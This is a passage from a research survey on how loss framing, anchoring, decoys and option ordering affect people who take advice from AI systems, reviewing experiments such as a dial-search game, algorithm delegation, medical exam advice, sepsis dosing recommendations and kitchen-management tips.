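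In *A Framework for Effective AI Recommendations in Cyber-Physical-Human Systems*, Dave, Bang and Malikopoulos (2024) tried to make the theory less dependent on one model of behaviour. They assume that a person's response to advice is influenced by a hidden internal state, which can include trust and self-confidence and can change over time. The algorithm uses an approximate model of the person, and they derived a limit on how much the approximation can reduce the return. But they also assume that the person never has information the algorithm lacks, which rules out one of the main good reasons to override the algorithm's advice.

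Testing a method on real people checks it more directly than simulation does. *Environment Design for Biased Decision Makers* presents algorithms that change a decision problem to influence people with biases about time, such as present bias. It tests the algorithms in simulations and on recruited workers. *When To Seek Help* (2024) goes further by fitting a model of people's trust to data from one experiment and testing the resulting policy in a second. In that study the roles are reversed, with the robot deciding when to ask the human for help.

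## Experiments on framing and loss aversion

Experiments with real people can test whether describing something as a loss instead of a gain (a loss frame) changes how they use an AI's help. In the experiments below, people shared a task with an AI, decided whether to hand it a decision, or read a language model's analysis before answering, but none of them chose among whole policies.

### Searching with an AI helper

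The dial experiment by Gurney and colleagues comes closest to a sequential problem. Each player had two dials with 24 positions each and looked for the highest-scoring of the 576 combinations. They could learn a combination's score only by testing it, and they decided when to stop and submit their choice. Neighbouring combinations had similar scores, so the scores formed a landscape of hills and valleys. Some landscapes had one peak and others had four, where a player could mistake a lower peak for the highest.

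Each player searched one landscape of each kind alone and then one of each kind with an AI helper, which took over the right-hand dial. After the player set the left dial, the helper compared the right dial's previous position with a new one and chose between them. The helper was a simple search routine that made larger jumps and accepted worse scores more readily early in the search than later. Players knew that an AI would help them, but not how it worked.

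About half the players saw their scores as points gained, between 0 and 100, and the rest saw them as points lost, between −100 and 0. Higher scores earned a larger bonus in both groups. About half of each group also saw an anchor, the best possible score, above the dials.

Gurney and colleagues divided each score by the landscape's average, so a player who chose at random would get about 2 in total for two landscapes. The 397 players they analysed averaged 3.718 alone and 3.613 with the helper. The changes from working alone to working with the helper were:

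| Players | Change in number of settings tested | Change in adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| All | −12.8 | −0.105 |
| Gain frame | −6.1 | −0.029 (not significant) |
| Loss frame | −20.0 | −0.186 |
| Best score shown | −6.4 | −0.121 |
| Best score not shown | −19.1 | −0.090 (not significant) |

The loss frame accounts for most of the fall in scores. Its drop of 0.186 is about 11% of what the average player, working alone, gained over random choice. (Two sentences in the paper's results describe the loss group as doing significantly better, but the means and the paper's own discussion show that it did worse with the helper.)

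Players mainly cut back on fine-tuning. They tested fewer settings close to ones they already knew, but about as many distant ones as before (13.6 compared with 13.4). Gurney and colleagues suggest that players expected the AI to do the fine-tuning for them. The AI was most erratic early on, so stopping early may have been especially harmful to their results.

Tiredness probably doesn't explain the shorter searches. Players tested about five fewer settings per landscape when the helper arrived, but the number fell by less than two between the two solo landscapes and by less than one between the two shared ones. The fall in scores is harder to interpret because no group searched all four landscapes alone, and players with a helper also lost control of a dial, which could lower scores even if they tried just as hard.

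The comparison between frames is stronger because both groups had the same helper. But the loss group also had more effort to cut, because people who worked alone searched more when scores appeared as losses, apparently to avoid those losses (Gurney, *Understanding How Humans Make Decisions*, 2025). Some of the loss group's larger drop in scores could therefore come from losing the advantage of that extra searching. The experiment shows that working with the helper lowered scores more in the loss frame, but not that loss-frame players ended up with worse scores than gain-frame players.

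The displayed best score is a weak test of anchoring because, unlike the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune, it was true and useful. A player who has found a score of 71 and knows that the maximum is 72 has a good reason to stop. Players who saw the best score had also searched less when alone, so they had less effort to cut when the helper arrived. Their scores fell slightly more than the other players' scores, but the difference was not significant. Better evidence of anchoring comes from players who did not see the best score. According to Gurney, they tended to use their previous task as an anchor, even though scores on one landscape were a poor guide to the best score on the next.

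### Handing the decision to an algorithm

Players of the dial game could not refuse the helper. Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, gave 200 German students a single choice about who should make an investment for them, an algorithm or a human expert. All the students first did the same tedious coding task. Half received €5 for it in cash and then faced a possible loss of €3. The other half earned €2 and had a chance to gain €3. Everyone would therefore end up with either €2 or €5:

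| | Algorithm | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Loss frame: chance of losing €3 | 30% | 40% |
| Gain frame: chance of gaining €3 | 70% | 60% |
| Average final amount in either frame | €4.10 | €3.80 |

The algorithm was the better choice in both frames, whatever a student's attitude to risk, because it offered the same two outcomes with a higher chance of the good one. In the gain frame, 91% of students chose it, compared with 77% in the loss frame, a statistically significant difference. The average outcome loss was 2.7 cents in the gain frame (9% × 30 cents) and 6.9 cents in the loss frame (23% × 30 cents). The loss frame therefore cost about 4 cents per student, or 1% of the algorithm's average payout.

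Bizer and colleagues had expected the opposite result. Prospect theory explains why. With a loss-aversion factor of 2.25 and no other distortions, the algorithm's advantage is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 in the gain frame and 2.25 × 0.30 = 0.675 in the loss frame. If a student's dislike of handing decisions to algorithms subtracts 0.50 from this advantage, the student would choose the expert in the gain frame and the algorithm in the loss frame.

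A student would switch in the direction Bizer and colleagues observed only if the dislike were below 0.30 in the gain frame and above 0.675 in the loss frame, more than double. Bizer and colleagues think something like this happened. They cite earlier experiments in which people avoided algorithms more when mistakes had serious consequences, and argue that losing money already earned feels more serious than missing a gain.

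A simpler explanation is that some students picked the larger percentage without thinking about it. They would then choose the algorithm in the gain frame (70% over 60%) and the expert in the loss frame (40% over 30%). Asking another group to choose between a better and a worse human expert would show whether the result had anything to do with algorithms, but the experiment had no such group.

Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, found that people's preference for human over AI assistants depended on whether they stood to gain or lose money. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred to delegate a task to a human, even after seeing evidence that the AI did it better. When poor performance instead took money away from an amount they already had, they delegated to humans and AI at similar rates. The result held for tasks of different complexity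 and different amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to greater situational awareness, meaning that people who could lose money paid closer attention to the task and its circumstances.

Even if a loss frame removes people's preference for humans, many can still choose the less accurate assistant. Suppose the AI gets 80% of tasks right and the human 70%. If 30% of people choose the AI, average accuracy is 73%, which is 7 points lower than if everyone chose it. If the loss frame raises that share to half, average accuracy rises to 75%, recovering only 2 of the 7 points.

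### Why the results point in different directions

The three experiments disagree about whether a loss frame makes people rely on AI more:

| Experiment | What people decided | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurney and colleagues | How long to search with an AI helper | Tested 6 fewer settings than alone | Tested 20 fewer settings than alone |
| Bockstedt and Buckman | Whether to delegate to a human or an AI | Strong preference for the human | Similar rates for both |
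| Bizer and colleagues | Whether an algorithm or an expert should invest | 91% chose the algorithm | 77% chose the algorithm |

Bizer and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, in which the difference between gains and losses affected people's trust in human recommendations but not in an algorithm's.

The results may disagree partly because the studies differ in what counts as relying on the AI. In the dial game, players could rely on the helper only by doing less themselves, and they had no information about how good it was. In the two delegation studies, people chose who should act, and at least some knew the AI was better. More reliance was therefore harmful in the dial game but useful in the delegation studies.

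The participants' starting preferences also differed. Bizer and colleagues' students already chose the algorithm 91% of the time in the gain frame, so their reliance had little room to rise, while Bockstedt and Buckman's participants started with a strong preference for humans. Both groups moved towards an even split, as they would if the threat of a loss simply made people choose more erratically. The evidence that losses made people more attentive counts against this explanation, but pressure could increase both attention and erratic choice.

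The attention explanation also fits the dial game poorly. Loss-frame players searched more when alone, but if they had stayed more alert after the helper arrived, they should have noticed its limits sooner. They may have welcomed the helper as relief from the extra work. An experiment that varied the frame, the AI's quality and whether people could refuse its help within one task could test these explanations.

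In all three experiments, the reference point was an amount of money or a score. None of them tested McLaughlin and Spiess's idea that the recommendation itself becomes the reference point.

### When framing changes the advice itself

Researchers wrote the descriptions in these experiments, but people who ask a language model for advice describe the options themselves, and their wording can change the recommendation. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, tested this with seven models released between 2024 and 2026. They wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and consumer law. Each scenario gave either the probability of success or the matching probability of failure, such as a 60% chance that a treatment works or a 40% chance that it does not. The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to the proposed action.

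The answer differed between the two descriptions in 32.4% of cases, ranging from 21.6% for the most consistent model to 63.3% for the least. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6% of cases. Most of the changes were from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain" when the prompt gave the probability of failure.

In the classic disease problem, the loss frame described both programmes as losses and encouraged risk-taking. Zhang and colleagues described only the proposed action as likely or unlikely to fail, which makes that action look worse. This difference may explain why the two results seem opposite. A designer who describes one recommended policy by its failure rate and the others by their success rates might therefore put people off that policy, while describing every policy by its losses might encourage risk-taking.

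Stating both probabilities nearly removed the framing effect. In a follow-up with three of the models, the share of answers that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, close to the rate of about 7.1% when an identical prompt was repeated. Telling the model to work out the other probability and ignore the framing was less effective, with 22.8% of answers still changing.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, three raters who did not know which description had produced each answer judged the answers to loss-framed prompts riskier in tone and more directive, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. A person who asks about the chance of failure could therefore be subject to framing twice, through their own reaction to the number and through more cautious advice, although the study did not test how the advice affected people's decisions.

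Framing can change the probabilities a model reports without changing its choice. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes tests of a decision model called Jev on choices between a certain and a risky option. In one problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 gain-frame trials and in 485 of 500 loss-frame trials. In an edited version, it chose the certain option every time, but the loss frame lowered the probability it assigned to the risky option by an average of 10.7 percentage points. The frame might therefore influence someone who used those probabilities to decide, even though its effect would not be visible from Jev's choice alone.

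### How a model's wording affects its readers

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's wording affects the person who reads it. It uses a rational benchmark, as Guo and colleagues do, but here the loss comes from how people respond to the way the information is presented.

For example, suppose a successful treatment is worth 10 and a failed one costs 15. A doctor who thinks the chance of success is 50% will not treat, because treatment would be worth −2.5 on average. An AI then reports, correctly, that the chance for this patient is 70%. Treatment is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5, so the information is worth 2.5 to a rational doctor. But if the report emphasizes the failures and this leads the doctor to give them 2.25 times their normal weight, treatment will seem worth about −3.1. The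 doctor will still not treat, and will gain nothing from the AI's information.

In one experiment, 162 people who reported medical training or experience answered questions from the US medical licensing exam. They then read an analysis by one of eight language models and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. But people switched from the right answer to a wrong one in an average of 2.8% of cases. This rate ranged from zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 6.6% for a small open model.

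People's explanations for changing their answers suggest several biases. Deference to the AI as an authority was the most common, appearing in 58.9% of the explanations that Cheng and colleagues coded. Loss aversion may have influenced one participant who at first answered correctly about a patient with earwax and good hearing. The AI's analysis raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss, and the participant changed the answer to avoid missing it.

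These explanations do not show that the wording caused the mistakes, because no group read the same facts in neutral language. Some people followed bad advice, as 10.3% of those whose first answer was right switched to a wrong one when the AI's answer was wrong. Another 5.6% switched to a wrong answer even when the AI's answer was right. The wording could explain those cases, but so could misreading or second thoughts.

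Cheng and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in a separate test with simulated readers. They gave each of the eight models the same set of facts to present, then had another language model play both a rational reader and a biased one. When GPT-5.1 presented the facts, the rational reader got 92.3% of the answers right and the biased reader 91.9%. When the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B presented them, the figures were 80.1% and 74.0%.

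Even the rational reader's accuracy varied from 74.9% to 93.6%, depending on which model presented the facts. Its accuracy should have been about the same for every model if all the versions had conveyed the same information equally well. The weaker models probably left out or garbled some facts, so the test may not have fully separated the effect of wording from the effect of information.

AI advice can also reduce bias. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults, some of whom had AI advice on four scenarios that each tested a different bias. Whether the advice helped depended on the bias and on how the AI presented its support.

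### Framing at the end of a conversation

A framing effect may also depend on what people were doing just before choosing. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) analysed the choices of 1,648 people who talked to a chatbot and then faced one of six classic choice problems. The chatbot presented the options but did not recommend any. Some people had first answered simple yes-or-no questions about a topic such as music. Others had compared several artists by pay, ratings and number of shows. Each artist was described in relation to earlier ones, and people had to remember the details of the last artist.

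The harder conversation strengthened the framing effect in two of the three problems. In a version of the disease problem, the effect size rose from 0.21 to 0.73. If choices were centred on an even split, the gap between frames would have grown from about 10 percentage points to 36. The effect size for a message about the environmental benefits of public transport rose from 0.23 to 0.57. The third problem, which described the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes, showed no significant framing effect after either conversation.

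The other three problems tested status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the option already in place. Two showed a clear bias and one did not, and the difficulty of the conversation made no significant difference to any of them. If these results carry over to advice, a long and demanding exchange with an AI could make people more sensitive to how it frames a policy without making them more attached to their current one. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) reports two studies, with 1,199 people in total, on whether presenting an algorithm as the conventional option can offset people's tendency to judge its errors more harshly than a human's.

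Pilli and Nallur also tested whether language models could predict each person's choice. A system that could do this might detect when someone was likely to make a biased choice and present the options differently. Given demographic details and the preceding conversation, GPT-4.1, the model that matched people's behaviour best overall, correctly predicted 76% of choices about investments, 63% about transport, 60% in the disease problem and 48% about restaurants.

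Replacing people's replies in the conversation with random text hardly changed the accuracy. The model was apparently responding to the kind of conversation people had had, and made little use of what each person had said. It also exaggerated the effect of framing. When told only that it was a participant in a study, it produced an effect size of 1.77 for the disease problem after the simple conversation, compared with 0.21 for real people. Around an even split, those are gaps of about 77 and 10 percentage points. Telling the models to act like people with strong biases made them show biases even in problems where the human participants had shown none. A designer who tested descriptions of a policy on such a model could therefore greatly overestimate their effect on real people's choices.

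## Experiments on anchoring and on the list of options

An AI's answer can act as an anchor, and so can a person's own recent decisions or the first option on a screen. The experiments below gave people a single recommendation they could refuse, a series of cases to judge, or a short list of options. Some measured whether decisions got worse, and others only how much they changed.

### More time to disagree

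Rastogi and colleagues tested whether extra time reduces anchoring, which their formula represents as too much weight on the AI's answer. Forty-seven online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class, using ten facts about each student, such as past failures, absences and weekly study hours. The workers first practised on 15 students. Rastogi and colleagues told them that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice cases on which it had that accuracy.

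The test had 36 students, and this time the workers saw the AI's prediction before answering. Rastogi and colleagues reversed the AI's correct predictions for eight students of medium difficulty, which left it right only 58% of the time. The four blocks of nine students allowed 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student, in random order for each worker. Workers could not move on early.

Workers agreed with the reversed predictions 52% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 33% of the time when they had 25. There were only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong prediction meant answering correctly, and the extra 15 seconds led to about 1.5 more correct answers over eight such cases. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per extra second) because each worker saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit. For the other 28 students, workers disagreed with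 the AI about 10% of the time at every limit.

Extra time can also lead people to reject good advice. If the AI is right 60% of the time, more disagreement raises accuracy only if the rate at which people reject wrong advice rises more than 1.5 times (0.6/0.4) as much as the rate at which they reject right advice. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the factor is 5.7. Rastogi and colleagues therefore proposed giving people the most time when the AI's confidence is low and the least when it is high. They proved that this is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time, but the proof relies heavily on the assumption that extra time never hurts when confidence is low and never helps when it is high.

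The rule was tested on 479 new workers and 40 students. In this test, the AI lacked three facts that the workers could see, and on its own it was right 60% of the time.

| Group | Seconds per student | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, equal time | 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
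| AI, time set by its confidence | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The time rule alone had no measurable effect. Workers who also saw whether the AI's confidence was "low" or "high" did significantly better when the AI was unsure and wrong, but this closed only about a quarter of the gap between workers with an AI and those without one. No group saw the confidence labels without the time rule, so the labels alone may explain the improvement. Workers who saw the labels were not significantly more accurate overall than the other groups with an AI.

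This experiment measured outcomes as well as agreement. Workers with the AI did about as well as workers without it, because the advice mostly changed which students they got wrong. They did slightly better than if they had always followed the AI.

### Whether following the advice was a mistake

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that the workers had good reason to follow the AI. They had heard that it was 85% accurate and had watched it perform at that level in practice.

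Rastogi and colleagues' formula supports the objection. A prediction from an AI that is right 85% of the time should multiply the odds of its answer by 0.85/0.15, or 5.7. Someone whose own evidence favours the other answer by three to one should still follow the AI. At the AI's real accuracy of 58%, the factor is only 1.4, and the same person should override the AI. A worker who believed the experimenters' figure of 85% would therefore look anchored even while weighing the evidence correctly.

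The objection does not explain the effect of time, because the stated accuracy was the same at every time limit. But it is also sensible to rely on a trusted adviser when people have only ten seconds to think. The first experiment therefore shows that time pressure makes people more likely to follow wrong advice, but not that they gave the AI more weight than it seemed to deserve.

Collins also argues that people more often adjust an algorithm's answer too much than too little. In data from an earlier experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who chose to use a model and could change ten of its estimates made the results worse. Collins also cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. If the AI in the student task had really been 85% accurate, slowing people down might have led them to give fewer right answers.

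### Anchoring on one's own earlier decisions

People who judge many cases in a row may anchor on their own recent judgments. For example, an average applicant may look strong after a run of weak ones. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, looked for this effect in 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers of applications to a graduate programme at a large US university. The reviewers had no advice from an algorithm.

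Echterhoff and colleagues trained a classifier to judge each application without information about its place in the sequence. The longer a reviewer had gone without accepting anyone, the less clearly the classifier's output supported the reviewer's next decision. They measured bias by correlating the number of decisions since the last acceptance with the next decision. The correlation was −0.25 for the applications and −0.22 in a second dataset of 3,570 decisions by 90 online workers, who read product reviews and said whether the products interested them.

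These correlations are weak evidence of anchoring. They are negative, which means that runs of rejections tended to continue, whereas an average applicant who benefits from following weak ones would end such a run. Differences in strictness between reviewers can also produce the same figure. If half the reviewers accept 50% of applicants, the other half accept 10%, and earlier decisions influence nobody, then long gaps between acceptances come mostly from the strict reviewers, who are also likely to reject the next applicant. Over long sequences, the correlation in this example is −0.22.

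Echterhoff and colleagues modelled the anchor in two ways. In the simpler model, the probability that a reviewer is anchored x decisions after the last acceptance is

1 − λe^(−λx)

where λ (here not the loss-aversion factor) comes from fitting the curve to the data. If λ were 0.5, the probability would be 50% just after an acceptance and 96% five decisions later. When a random draw with this probability marks a reviewer as anchored, the method can change a rejection to an acceptance if the classifier favours accepting. This raised agreement with the admissions committee's final decisions by about 2%. But the classifier had learned from the committee's decisions, so giving it some of the reviewers' choices could raise agreement even if nobody was anchored.

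The second model is a neural network that predicts the person's next decision from their past decisions and the classifier's predictions. Its internal state serves as an estimate of the current anchor. Another algorithm uses that estimate to choose which case to show the person next, so that the anchor has less effect.

Echterhoff and colleagues tested this reordering only on the product reviews, because they considered an experiment on real applicants unethical. Compared with a random order, the reordering raised agreement with the products' star ratings by just over 7% and weakened the correlation from −0.22 to as little as −0.15. Simply alternating strong and weak reviews raised agreement by 3%.

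Reordering is appealing because people still see the same information about each case. But the 7% is a change in agreement with the star rating, not a reduction in outcome loss. The customer who wrote the review gave the rating, and a worker can reasonably have no interest in a book that someone else loved. If the learned order also contained more clear-cut reviews, agreement would have risen without any change in bias.

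The method also requires cases that can come in any order, such as admissions files. It does not suit the steps of a patient's treatment, which a doctor cannot rearrange freely.

### Doctors and recommended doses

Two studies tested how much a recommended dose changes what intensive-care doctors prescribe for sepsis. In both, doctors saw one recommendation at a time and could ignore it.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed patient records on a computer to 86 doctors, who chose fluid and vasopressor doses for the next hour. For some patients, the doctors saw only the record. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, the dose recommended by the AI Clinician, or that dose with a list of the facts behind it. The AI Clinician's doses came from reinforcement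 learning, a method that learns a policy for a sequential problem. The average differences from the doses that doctors chose with the record alone were:

| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI's dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI's dose with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

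These figures ignore direction, so a dose 50 ml above the comparison and one 50 ml below it both count as 50. Ordinary disagreement between doctors therefore adds to every number in the table, and the AI did not pull the average prescription 90 ml towards its recommendation. The 20 ml difference between the AI's dose and other doctors' doses is also hard to attribute to the source of the advice, because doctors saw the AI's advice as a single number and their colleagues' doses as a spread, and a single number may be the stronger anchor.

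Adding an explanation had no measurable effect, and doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow them more closely. Neither years of experience nor attitude to AI clearly predicted how close a doctor's dose was to the AI's. Doses varied less between doctors when the AI recommended a lower dose than doctors chose alone, and more when it recommended a higher one, possibly because some doctors accept a high dose and others refuse it.

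Nagendran and colleagues measured only this shift in choice. Nobody knows the best dose for these patients, so moving towards the AI's recommendation could have been an improvement or a mistake.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring harm by giving doctors some plainly dangerous advice. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six simulated patients in a mock ward, with a mannequin, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses, saw the AI's recommendation, and chose again. They also said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The research team had written all the recommendations. Each doctor received four safe ones and two that called for extreme overdoses or underdoses.

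Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The figure for unsafe advice rises to 92% if it includes cases in which the doctor asked for a senior opinion. The team defined "unsafe" conservatively, using extreme doses. Moderately wrong doses would be harder to notice, and the team acknowledged that its definition could exaggerate how often doctors would catch dangerous advice.

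The study also measured the AI's influence on each prescription:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who moves from 100 ml to 130 ml after a recommendation of 200 ml has an influence score of 0.3. The scores did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. If they really were equal, extreme advice would move prescriptions further. With the same score of 0.3, a recommendation of 600 ml would lead to a final dose of 250 ml. A doctor might therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move their own prescription closer to it. However, a study of 38 doctors could easily have missed a real difference in the scores.

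The two studies also differed in when the advice appeared. Nagendran and colleagues showed the recommended dose alongside the patient's record, while Festor and colleagues showed it after the doctor had prescribed. According to *Looking For Cognitive Bias In AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (de Brito Duarte and Campos, 2024), advice that people see at the start can become their anchor, whereas they judge later advice against their own first estimate. Asking people for their own answer first may therefore protect them from bad advice but also make good advice easier to dismiss.

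### A decoy in the list

When an algorithm recommends several options, a decoy among them can affect which of the others people choose. A decoy is an option that is clearly worse than another option, and sellers add decoys to make the better option look more attractive.

The Behavioural Insights Team tested one in its 2025 trial of AI advice. Everyone chose between an online magazine subscription for $59 (or £43) and a combined print and online subscription for $125 (£92). Half of them also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription for the same $125. One group had no help, and a second could consult a language model if they wished. A third had to send the model at least one message before answering. A fourth had to do the same, but their model asked questions to make them reflect and did not give answers. The team's regression implies roughly these shares for the cheap option:

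| Help from the language model | Chose the cheap option, no decoy | Chose the cheap option, with decoy | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 68% | 10 |
| Optional | 83% | 65% | 18 |
| Required | 85% | 55% | 30 |
| Required, reflective questions only | 81% | 64% | 17 |

Sellers add a decoy to raise the share of people choosing the combined subscription, but without the model that share did not rise. The 10% who left the cheap option must therefore have been matched by an equal number choosing the decoy. The decoy gave them less than the combined subscription for the same price, so they were clearly worse off, however much they valued magazines.

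The fall was 20 points larger with required help than without help. The team's own tests of the model suggest a reason. With two options, the model's advice could include a warning that the expensive one was there to distort people's sense of price, which favoured the cheap one. With three, the model could correctly label the decoy a trick but then recommend the combined subscription as the logical choice because it was better than the decoy, which repeated the comparison the decoy was meant to provoke.

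The trial does not show which subscription people really wanted, so most of the 30-point fall can be counted only as a change in choices, not as an improvement. Dropout also weakens the comparison. In the group without help, 94% of people finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the model and 65% of those whose model asked reflective questions. The team calculated that in the worst case, dropout could explain much of the difference or even reverse it. When everyone later chose between gym memberships without the model, the size of the decoy effect did not differ significantly between the groups.

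The same model was much better at countering a numerical anchor. People judged whether the number of babies born in the US each day was above or below a random number, either 100 or 50,000, and then estimated it. The true figure is about 9,900. Without help, the higher anchor raised the median estimate by about 24,000. When people were required to use the model's help, it raised the median by about 2,000. Reflective questions made no significant difference. The model could supply a figure close to the truth, but no such figure exists for a choice between policies that depends on someone's goals.

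Unlike a list of Pareto-optimal policies, which excludes plain decoys by definition, a list of actions that are "close enough" to the best may include them. An example is a dose that matches another on survival but has worse side effects.

### The first solution on the screen

Even when a list has no decoys, people have to see some option first. In interactive multi-objective optimisation, there may be thousands of Pareto-optimal solutions, so people start with one or a few. They say what they would like to improve, and the program calculates another solution, until they are satisfied.

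In a 1997 paper, Korhonen and Wallenius drew on practical experience and experiments to examine how people behave in this process. According to Ceyhan's summary in *ParetoChat* (2026), they found that people make mistakes, return to options they had rejected, and discover their preferences as they go. People often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied, tired or more sensitive to losses than to gains. The solution they choose may also depend on where they started and which alternatives they saw. Ceyhan gives no figures for the size of this effect.

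Loss aversion is enough to produce it. Ceyhan's paper describes a chat program that turns requests in plain language into settings for an optimiser, and tries it on past data from a food delivery company. For one set of 349 orders and 284 couriers, the program found these plans, among others:

| Plan | Delivery delay (minutes) | Travel to pick up orders (minutes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 144 | 381 | 525 |
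| B | 158 | 350 | 508 |
| C | 166 | 340 | 506 |

Suppose a manager wants the lowest total but compares each plan with the one already on the screen, and gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. Moving from A to B saves 31 minutes of travel and adds 14 minutes of delay, which feel like 31.5. Moving from A to C saves 41 minutes of travel and adds 22 minutes of delay, which feel like 49.5. The manager therefore stays with A, which leads to an outcome loss of 19 minutes. A manager who starts with C also stays there and has no outcome loss.

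With Brown and colleagues' average factor of 1.955, the order of the offers also matters. The manager would now move from A to B, because the 14 minutes feel like 27, but would still refuse to go directly from A to C, because the 22 extra minutes of delay feel like 43. The total ends up at 508 minutes if the program offers B first and stays at 525 if it offers only C.

Ceyhan did measure something close to outcome loss, but used a language model as the decision maker. The model had fixed preferences, hidden from the chat program, so the distance between its final choice and the best available solution was known. On test problems with three goals and about 4,900 Pareto-optimal solutions on average, the model looked at about six solutions before stopping. In the runs with the simpler form of preferences, its choice fell short of the best by 4.2% of the range between the best and worst Pareto-optimal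 solutions, and it found the best in one run out of 30. When told to continue for at least 15 rounds, it fell short by 1.7% and found the best in nine runs. Stopping early therefore leads to worse choices even when the decision maker's preferences never change. The test cannot show how a starting point affects people whose preferences form during the search.

Ceyhan writes that many of the questions Korhonen and Wallenius raised are still unresolved, and that a language model does not settle them. The chat program does not systematically detect goals the user has left out, and it cannot support a group that disagrees. It can also misinterpret requests. In a second set of orders, the user asked three times for the lowest possible delivery delay, and each time the program still gave some weight to the other goals. When the user finally named the right method, the program returned a plan with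 the same delivery delay and travel time as the previous one, but six more minutes of delay in picking up orders. The new plan was a decoy because it was worse than the previous plan on one goal and better on none.

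## Experiments in which one decision affects the next

In a long treatment or an emergency, a mistake in one decision can make the next one harder. This could not happen in most of the experiments so far, but three used games in which it could. One gave players a rule of thumb for running a kitchen, another limited which fires they could put out at each step, and a third gave them two AI advisers in a naval battle.

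### A correct tip that looked wrong

Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, built a game in which the player manages a kitchen and has to serve four burgers in as few steps as possible. Someone must chop the meat for each burger, then cook it, then plate it. The workers need different numbers of steps for each task:

| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
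|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

Players learned these speeds only by assigning tasks. The game involved no chance, so the same moves always gave the same result.

Everyone played two rounds with all three workers. The best plan for that kitchen never lets the server cook. The chef then left, and players had four more rounds with only the sous-chef and the server. Bastani and colleagues told them that the best strategy had changed, and randomly gave them no tip or one of these:

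- "Server should cook twice." An algorithm produced this tip, and it is part of the best plan.
- "Server should cook once." This was the favourite of 172 earlier players, who chose from a list that also contained the algorithm's tip.
- "Sous-chef should plate twice." A naive program produced this one by looking for the most common difference between players' moves and the best policy, however little that difference mattered.

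The algorithm started from the earlier players' recorded moves and a policy learned by reinforcement learning. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards. The algorithm estimated the gain from a tip by adding up, over all the moments in a game when the tip applied,

Q(s, the tip's action) − Q(s, the player's action)

and averaging over the recorded games. It then chose the tip with the largest gain. This calculation assumes that the tip hardly changes which states players reach. In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's five-state example the assumption would fail, because following the advice once takes people to a state they handle badly.

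*Online Appendix for Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri, gives the average number of steps taken by the 1,011 people who completed the game. Without the chef, the game takes at least 34 steps.

| Tip | Steps, first round without the chef | Steps, last round | Reached 34 in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.73 | 37.82 | Under 1% |
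| Algorithm's | 38.19 | 37.14 | 19% |
| Human | 38.26 | 37.62 | Under 1% |
| Naive | 38.74 | 38.37 | Under 1% |

The algorithm's tip was the only one that led a sizeable share of players to the best plan, but its effect on average performance was smaller. In the last round, players without a tip took an average of 3.82 more steps than the best possible result. The tip reduced this to 3.14, closing 18% of the gap. The algorithm had predicted that the tip would save the average player 1.8 steps, but it saved only 0.68.

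One reason is that most people did not follow the algorithm's tip. Lee and Sinchaisri report in *Exploring non-adoption of tips for sequential decision-making* that adherence to it was 24–48%, compared with 83–88% for the human tip. Adherence to the algorithm's tip rose with practice, reaching 48% in the last round. Even then, only about four in ten of those who followed it by having the server cook twice (19% out of 48%) got the rest of the plan right.

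Players without any tip had the server cook once about as often as players given the human tip, so high adherence to that tip is weak evidence that it influenced them. Distrust of algorithms probably doesn't explain the difference, since nobody knew where the tips came from. In a pilot that 90 people completed, telling players that an AI had produced the tip made no significant difference.

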